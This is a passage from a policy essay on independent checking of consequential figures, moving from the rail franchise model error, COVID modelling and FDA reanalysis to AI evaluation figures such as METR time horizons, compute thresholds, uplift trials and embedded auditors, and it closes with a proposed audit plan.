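In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that First Group would replace Virgin as operator of the main railway line from London to Glasgow. First Group had offered payments worth £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin. An operator that promises too much may go bankrupt, so the department required the parent companies of risky bidders to guarantee a loan. It told bidders it would use a financial model to set the amount.

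The department had built that model for a different purpose. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), nobody carried out extra checks before using it for the loans. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as if they already included inflation. Even 2.5% annual inflation would raise prices by 38% over 13 years, and the contract was to last longer than that. First Group's loan was calculated at £252 million, but it should have been about £355 million on the department's other assumptions.

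The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) puts the understatement at nearly 50%. The error in the auditors' example is smaller, at 29% (£252 million against £355 million). Officials also made mistakes unrelated to inflation. A committee cut First Group's requirement to £190 million, after allowing for £10 million of other capital, and asked Virgin for £40 million even though the calculations showed that it needed no loan. Fixing the model would therefore not have made the competition fair.

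The department had several chances to find the error. In March 2012 the accountants Grant Thornton suggested loan sizes closer to the correct ones, but it is unclear what officials did with the report. In July a government review team spent three days reading documents and interviewing staff, then gave the project a green rating. The rating reassured senior managers, although the review was not designed to test the model. Virgin began complaining in June and sent a consultants' report on 10 August. A deputy director gave it a "high level review", and four days later the minister approved the award.

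Virgin might have found the error, but the department had refused to give bidders the model, partly because officials knew the model would be open to challenge.

Virgin went to court on 28 August. While helping to prepare the department's defence, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers examined the model and found the error. The department cancelled the competition on 3 October. By December it had spent or expected to spend £1.9 million on running the competition, £2.7 million on the court case and £4.3 million on reviews. The court case and reviews together came to 3.7 times the cost of running the competition. These figures exclude refunds to the bidders, which the auditors expected to be the largest cost.

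### Named owners and independent checkers

The failure led to a wider review of government models by Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official. HM Treasury published the report, *Review of quality assurance*, in March 2013, about five months after the government commissioned it. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the review's eight recommendations aimed to spread good practice that already existed in parts of government. One was that every model behind an important decision should have a named senior owner.

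The Treasury turned this into guidance in *The Aqua Book* (2015), and the Government Analysis Function published a revised edition, *The AQuA Book* (2025). A draft chapter, *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, separates the roles of the person who requests an analysis, the analyst who carries it out and the assurer who checks it. A team can fill any of these roles, but one individual is accountable for each. The analyst has to act on what the assurer finds, and the person who requested the analysis has to accept that it is fit for purpose.

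These rules address the rail failure well. The project had no clear senior owner between January and March 2012, when officials decided to use the wrong model. An owner might not have noticed the inflation mistake, but would have been responsible for having someone competent check the work. The rules are weaker where a whole department wants a particular answer, because they allow the independent checker to be a colleague from another team. Virgin had a much stronger reason than anyone in the department to keep looking for mistakes.

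### Re-running the Imperial College model

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the disease. The government imposed a lockdown a week later. The team did not release its code at first, so outsiders could not check whether it produced the published numbers.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, re-ran it that spring for CODECHECK, a project in which a reviewer runs a paper's code and certifies the result. According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen reproduced the report's key findings on how far restrictions would reduce deaths and demand for hospital care. The university's mathematics department, DAMTP, says a colleague helped and the simulations ran on its high-performance computer. Reproducing results can be easy when authors prepare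 for it. Eglen (2020) reports in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* that checking another Imperial paper on the epidemic took several hours of computing but was otherwise straightforward, because the authors had supplied all the code and a file that recreated their software set-up.

Eglen checked Report 9 by running a rewritten version of the program, which gave essentially the same answers. The check therefore did not show that the March code was free of bugs. Eglen also did not review the epidemiology.

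The epidemiology mattered more. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also reproduced the March predictions, but found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well only with a higher initial R0, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Report 9 used 2.4 as its main value. Small differences in R0 compound quickly. In the simplest calculation, one case leads to about 80 new infections in the fifth round of transmission if R0 is 2.4 (2.4^5), and 243 if it is 3. The code would pass a reproduction check with either value, because the check only tests whether the same inputs give the same outputs.

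CODECHECK settled a dispute. Critics had attacked the quality of the code, and some had suggested that nobody could reproduce the results. But the check came more than two months after the lockdown began, too late to inform the decision, though it could still reassure people about it.

### Checks required by law or regulation

Since 2005, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has required American government agencies to arrange outside review of influential science. Its rules, issued in December 2004, are stricter for "highly influential" scientific assessments (OMB, 2005). According to COGR, an association of research universities, these include assessments that are novel or controversial, or that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year.

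According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, agencies must disclose who their reviewers were and report on their reviews each year. They must also answer the reviewers in writing and explain any disagreement. This duty to respond is the most useful part of the rules because it prevents an agency from simply setting aside a critical review, the way the British transport department set aside Virgin's complaints.

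The rules are weaker on data. Reviewers must receive enough information to understand the methods, but nobody has to repeat the calculations. Even a careful reading of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper would not have shown which rows the formula covered. The EPA's *Office of Management and Budget's Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* also notes that agencies can largely choose the form of review, and that urgent health and safety findings are exempt. That exemption would probably have covered an American equivalent of Report 9.

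A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each patient's data, and the agency's own statisticians re-run the main analyses. The company pays a fee of more than $4 million for the whole review. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new kind of drug within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority application. The European Medicines Agency has relied more on companies' own analyses and did not start a pilot using raw data until 2022.

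FDA reviewers with such access reached a different conclusion from a journal article about the arthritis drug celecoxib. The article, published in 2000, reported a large trial in which celecoxib appeared to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older painkillers. It covered only the first six months, although the trial had lasted longer. The complete data showed no significant advantage in serious ulcer complications, and the FDA kept the standard ulcer warning on the label. Readers could not have found the discrepancy by checking the article's arithmetic, because its numbers were accurate for the six months they covered.

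### Replication teams and error bounties

Most research that influences policy never goes to a regulator. The Institute for Replication, a network of social scientists, tries to check some of it by organising teams to re-run the analyses in recent papers, sometimes at one-day events. In 2024 Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported its results for 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. The teams could fully reproduce the published numbers in more than 85% of cases, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, about 70% of the results held up.

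Many papers must therefore have been reproducible but wrong, since code with a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time it runs. These papers came from journals that generally require authors to share data and code, so error rates could be higher where authors do not expect anyone to check their work.

The ERROR programme pays people to look for mistakes in scientific papers. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig launched it in February 2024. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that Elson uses Reinhart and Rogoff's paper to argue that science handles errors badly. According to Horizons' *Peer review* (2024), authors who submit a paper receive 250 Swiss francs, and a reviewer who finds a mistake receives 250 to 2,000. The starting budget of 250,000 francs would pay for about 110 papers, leaving aside administration,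 even if every paper earned the top reward.

ERROR's drawback is that authors must agree to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains. Researchers who suspect a mistake in their own work have little reason to volunteer, so the error rate among ERROR's papers may be lower than in research generally. Reinhart sent Herndon the spreadsheet and told him to publish whatever he found, but later asked the critics not to share the file. Policymakers should not have to rely on authors' goodwill to check a number that affects national budgets.

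### What found the errors

These cases became known because someone found a problem or challenged a number, so they cannot show how many errors each kind of check misses. We can still use them to compare different checks of the same number.

| Check | Could the checkers open the working files? | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herndon's early attempts to reproduce the debt figures | No | After policymakers had used them | Could not reproduce the figures |
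| Herndon and colleagues' reanalysis | Yes | 11 days after receiving the file | Found the errors |
| Three-day review of the rail project | Its scope did not include testing the model | Before the award | Green rating |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers' work on the rail model | Yes | After the award, before anyone signed the contract | Found the inflation error |
| Eglen's check of Report 9 | Yes, in a rewritten version | After the lockdown | Reproduced the findings |

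Access to the raw data or the working model made the largest difference in finding mistakes. Herndon made no progress with the public data but needed less than two weeks once he had the spreadsheet. The rail reviewers had experience and official authority, but they relied on interviews and documents, which were not enough to reveal a mistake in the model's prices.

A deadline before the decision helps only when the checker has that access. The July rail review met its deadline but gave managers false confidence, which was arguably worse than no review. The FDA combines early access with a decision date, and the company cannot sell the drug for the new use until the agency has finished. This is expensive, but it keeps a government from having to check a number that it has already publicly committed to and must defend.

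Paying people to check numbers seems to affect whether the check happens more than how skilled the checker is. Herndon found the errors for coursework, and any of the economists who had cited the paper could have done the same with the file. Elson, Hussey and colleagues observe in *ERЯOR* that people discover most errors by coincidence and rarely get any reward for looking. Relying on a student to happen to choose the right paper is a poor safeguard for a figure that governments are using, so somebody has to be paid to check the important figures, including those behind AI policy.

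A duty to respond matters most when the checker is an outsider. For two months, the department answered Virgin's letters with reassurances. When Virgin sued, the department had to defend the calculation before a judge, so it finally asked someone to test the model, and the error came to light within five weeks.

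## Which independent checks would catch errors in AI figures early

Some errors in AI figures went unnoticed for only weeks, others for up to two years. How long they lasted had little to do with how hard they were to find. The table lists five of the problems described above, with the easiest check that would probably have caught each one sooner.

| Problem | Who found it | How long it stood | What the finder needed | Cheapest earlier check |
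|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's formula fitted badly, with an interval far too narrow | Besiroglu and colleagues | About two years | Data points read off a published chart | Comparing the interval with the paper's other estimates |
| A penalty in METR's curve fitting made recent time horizons too long; removing it shortened them by up to 20% | METR corrected it | About a year, if it was in the first version | METR's results and code | Running the program on invented results with a known horizon |
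| An outside estimate of Claude Opus 4's compute was probably at least three times too high | Anthropic's disclosure exposed it | Up to 11 months for models released in 2026 | The company's own records | Asking the company whether each model exceeded 10^26 |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial hid a consistent gain behind a strict correction | Gary Marcus, from OpenAI's own footnote | Less than a month | The published charts and footnote | Naming one main measure in advance |
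| The Active Site laboratory trial had too little power | The trial's own team | More than six months, until publication | The internet group's success rate | Recalculating power for lower success rates |

The Chinchilla error lasted longest, even though finding it required no inside information. Marcus read OpenAI's footnote within weeks, when people were already arguing about the trial. More scrutiny would not have settled the compute estimates, because only Anthropic had the records.

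No single check would have caught all five problems. The costs below are rough guesses based on how long similar work has taken.

| Check | Cost | Would have caught | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility arithmetic | An afternoon | Chinchilla's interval | Wrong numbers that look reasonable |
| Open data and code | A few days of the authors' time | Chinchilla's fit; the time-horizon penalty | Errors that nobody looks for |
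| Preregistration with power calculations | Days, or about two months with a pilot | The dispute over OpenAI's trial; Active Site's low power | Tasks that do not represent the danger |
| A second analysis before release | One analyst for a week or two | Chinchilla's fit; the time-horizon penalty | Assumptions that both teams share |
| Confidential access for auditors | Several people for weeks or months | The compute estimates | Poor judgement by the auditors, which the public cannot see |
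| Expiry dates | Almost nothing to set; a new estimate to renew | Figures that have gone out of date | Figures that were wrong from the start |

### Arithmetic on published numbers

Besiroglu and colleagues showed with one line of multiplication that the interval in the Chinchilla paper was implausible. They used a standard error from their own refit, but a referee in 2022 could have spotted the problem without that figure, because the interval excluded the Chinchilla paper's two other estimates of the same exponent.

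Counting observations can also show how much a result depends on a few of them. In late 2025 a forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. It argued that a developer could therefore improve its position on the chart by training on similar tasks.

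Checking the arithmetic won't catch a wrong number that looks reasonable. For example, the estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 was consistent with what outsiders knew about the model's price and the available chips, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would have accepted it.

### Open data and code

Outsiders who have the data can test assumptions that the original team did not. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reanalysed METR's results, defining the horizon instead by where a model's success curve crosses the human one. On this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 840,000 years. Under the assumption that people with better incentives would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon fell to 36 minutes. The difference shows how much this definition depends on the people METR timed, and neither number is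 a sensible estimate of what the model could do. The estimated date at which models reach human level was much less sensitive, according to the post.

Anyone with DeepMind's original code could have quickly found out why Chinchilla's confidence interval was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues blamed an optimiser that stopped too early. Sun and Xiao later found that the narrow interval reappears if the analyst starts each bootstrap refit from the finished fit, which is a common shortcut. Both explanations could be true.

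The good reasons for keeping some material private don't apply to scores. Developers can train on published test tasks, and a detailed plan for a biological attack could help an attacker. RAND published every team's score without the plans, and readers could calculate from those scores how little the trial could detect. Anthropic's 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, so a list of at most 30 scores would show what its unexplained ±13 meant without revealing anything about weapons.

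Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because the number to be checked is often the secret. According to IT之家, McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's compute would hurt the company competitively but thought the issue had become too important to keep the figure private. One company's disclosure can also encourage another's. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve a month after OpenAI published its own, and described this as responding in kind.

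### Power calculations before a trial

OpenAI could have named one main measure for its 2024 trial in advance with almost no extra effort. Making the trial more sensitive would have taken more effort, because a trial needs about 63 people in each group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation 80% of the time, and OpenAI had 25.

Active Site chose its main outcome and planned its sample size in advance. But it assumed that about 19% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and only 6.6% did. With about 76 people in each group, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 19%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Calculating power for several possible success rates takes an afternoon and would have shown how much the trial depended on that assumption.

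A pilot could then have tested it, with 20 novices first attempting the tasks using only the internet. The chance that at most one would succeed was 62% if the true success rate was 6.6%, but only 8% if it was 19%. One success or none would therefore have been a strong warning, though running the pilot would have delayed the trial by about two months.

A large enough trial would have been expensive, because detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes 250 to 280 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Making the tasks easier would also have helped, but policymakers would then have learned less about the danger from participants' success.

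### A laboratory trial every six months

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, argues in an article for METR that such trials should happen about twice a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models while that trial was running. They typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for a trial of each one. Righetti proposes continuing to run quick benchmarks on every release and using the trials to check whether those benchmarks predict what novices can do.

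Righetti thinks money is not the main obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, which is comparable to building a major biology benchmark. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing an additional model with people already recruited is straightforward. Companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials.

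Trials are limited by a shortage of people who can organise them. Active Site's trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. If later trials took as long, running two a year would require at least two such teams working in parallel, and very few people have done this work before. Righetti expects later trials to go faster now that the methods exist. I think staff, rather than money, will be the constraint for the next year or two, but funding also affects staffing, because people are more likely to build a career in running trials if there is steady funding for more than one.

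Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. Another trial the size of Active Site's would have close to an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large if 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again. It would miss most smaller gains, so governments should decide before the trial what size of gain would change their policy.

The strongest objection to twice-yearly trials is that results arrive after the models are in use. Righetti accepts this delay for decisions that a company can reverse. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. That reasoning fails for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant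 evidence. It would recruit new participants as new models come out. Companies should also build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since good filters probably take months to develop.

### A second analysis before release

If a second analyst had written a new program for METR's curve fitting, without the penalty, they would have found time horizons up to 20% shorter for the strongest models and asked why. Herndon and colleagues took 11 days to reanalyse the debt figures once they had the spreadsheet, so it is reasonable to allow a week or two for checking a figure of this kind. That delay hardly matters for a number that may stay in law for years. For a release decision, the second analyst could write the program and test it on invented data while the study is still running, then analyse the real results in a day.

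A second analysis is also useful when the first contains no mistake. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve to Claude Opus 4.6's results. The choice between reasonable methods changed the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The method that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model the same slope, whereas METR's standard method gives each model its own. A second team working before publication could have reported that range alongside the original estimate.

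Two teams can still share a wrong assumption. If both accept the same human completion times, their agreement is not evidence that those times are right.

### Legal powers and duties to update

The European Commission now has the strongest legal powers to check AI figures. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Companies outside the EU are covered if they offer their models there, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The office could therefore ask for a model's training compute and the records behind it without making either public, which largely answers the secrecy objection for compute thresholds.

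Staff will be a bigger constraint than legal powers. The unit responsible has 36 people. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will be above the European threshold by the end of 2028, which would mean three to eight models per current staff member. The office can check each model's compute total fairly easily, but it can't analyse a biological trial for every model.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary but sets no deadline, so the Commission can always conclude that an update is not necessary yet. The 10^25 figure has not changed since the draft of December 2023, although training has become much more efficient.

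California's SB 53 schedules yearly recommendations on its definition of a frontier model, starting in January 2027. But the definition is in the statute, so the legislature would still have to pass an amendment to change it.

Government institutes can test models themselves. Most tests limit how much computing an AI agent may use on a task, and the UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising this limit changed both the models' measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to move. Someone outside who only read a benchmark score could not have discovered this, because it takes access to the models and money to run them for longer.

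### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to recheck a figure even if nobody suspects a mistake. The temporary 10^26 threshold in the White House's executive order had no end date, and the number remained in state law after the order ended. Kumar and Manning report that a US export control framework also used it.

The law should require the regulator to publish a decision every 12 months to keep or change the legal threshold, along with a count of the models above it and a list of the most capable models below it. A threshold that lapsed would leave the law covering no models, and one that rose automatically with the largest training runs would exclude many of the efficient Claude models. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, also want regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

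The regulator would need its own list of models for this. Epoch AI warns that its projections become less complete as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be well documented or to count as notable.

Trial results also need expiry dates. Labeling the Active Site result, for example, "valid until the next trial, or for 12 months" would warn governments not to apply it to newer models without thinking.

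### Auditors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says it cannot share compute and training information with the public, so an auditor with this access could confirm figures that nobody else can.

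The arrangement has already produced one public disagreement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Audits should produce findings like this, which concern whether a model crossed a threshold the company set itself. But this one came in November, about three months after the report.

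Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

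Confidential access works much better for some figures than others. If an auditor inspects the records and reports that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, readers lose little by not seeing the records themselves. But they have to trust the auditor's judgement when the auditor concludes from ambiguous evidence that the risk is low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. I agree about that risk, but the number of operations used to train a model is a definite claim that auditors could start verifying now.

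Auditors also become targets for anyone who wants the companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Inspecting records on the companies' premises, without taking copies, would reduce this danger.

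### Checkers who are close to the companies

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding also came through a RAND programme whose funder is financed mainly by investors in Anthropic.

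The funding argument is the weakest of these, because the chain is long and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Gyges's point about authority is much stronger, because METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it will contradict the company in public, although the two agreed on the main question of how large the risk was.

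Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not address friendships, shared offices or a shared view of the danger. A law could make evaluators' access permanent, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Until then, the cheapest improvement would be to publish the terms of access and commission at least one check from people who expect the company to be wrong. Gyges suggests having an accounting firm review METR for conflicts of interest, which would also cost little compared with the importance of the work.

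The problem is wider than METR. SecureBio staff helped with the Active Site trial and later reanalysed it, and Anson Ho led both of the main estimates of algorithmic progress. Few people have the necessary skills, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave hardly anyone to check the figures. Statisticians from outside AI can do some of this work, as the Berkeley reanalysis of METR's time horizons showed, because finding an error in a curve fit does not require expertise in AI.

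### An audit plan for the 3.6-month doubling time

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and outsiders have had little time to test it. Suppose a regulator wants developers to repeat their safety tests each time the longest time horizon triples. Tripling takes just under six months at the new rate and about eleven months at the older rate of seven months per doubling, so the regulator has to choose between requiring tests twice a year and once a year.

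Before opening the data, the auditors should write down which results would change the testing schedule. They might agree that twice-yearly testing is justified if the horizon doubles in less than five months, which means it triples in less than eight.

Auditors can then work out where to look with an hour of arithmetic. The rise in the best horizon since March 2025 implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 5.3 months if the longest tasks take people half as long as METR estimated. A doubling time of 5.3 months would fail the auditors' test, so the audit should concentrate on the longest tasks.

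A statistician who has never worked with METR would next spend about two weeks analyzing the results of individual attempts, which METR would have to share. The statistician should write a new program, check that it recovers the right answer from invented data, and then vary the curve, the starting date and the set of models. The statistician should choose these variations before reading the robustness checks that Kinniment and colleagues ran.

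Most of the money should pay for people to attempt long tasks whose completion times METR has only estimated. If individual attempts and expert estimates vary as much on these tasks as METR found in its March note, having two people complete each of 23 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting that the estimates are twice as long as they should be. For tasks of about 16 hours, that is 736 hours of work, or about $74,000 at $100 an hour, plus the cost of any failed attempts.

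The auditors should also rerun some tasks with a larger computing budget, using one model from early 2025 and one from late 2026. If the extra budget doubled the newer model's horizon and left the older one's unchanged, the doubling time would fall from 4.2 months to 3.5.

The whole audit would cost roughly $100,000, excluding the cost of running the models, which is about a twentieth of the cost of the Active Site trial. It would take perhaps three months, mostly to recruit and time people. The result should expire after six months, or earlier if a model begins to pass nearly all of the longest tasks. The regulator can require tests twice a year from the start, without waiting for the audit to finish, and relax the schedule if the long tasks turn out to be much shorter than METR estimated.
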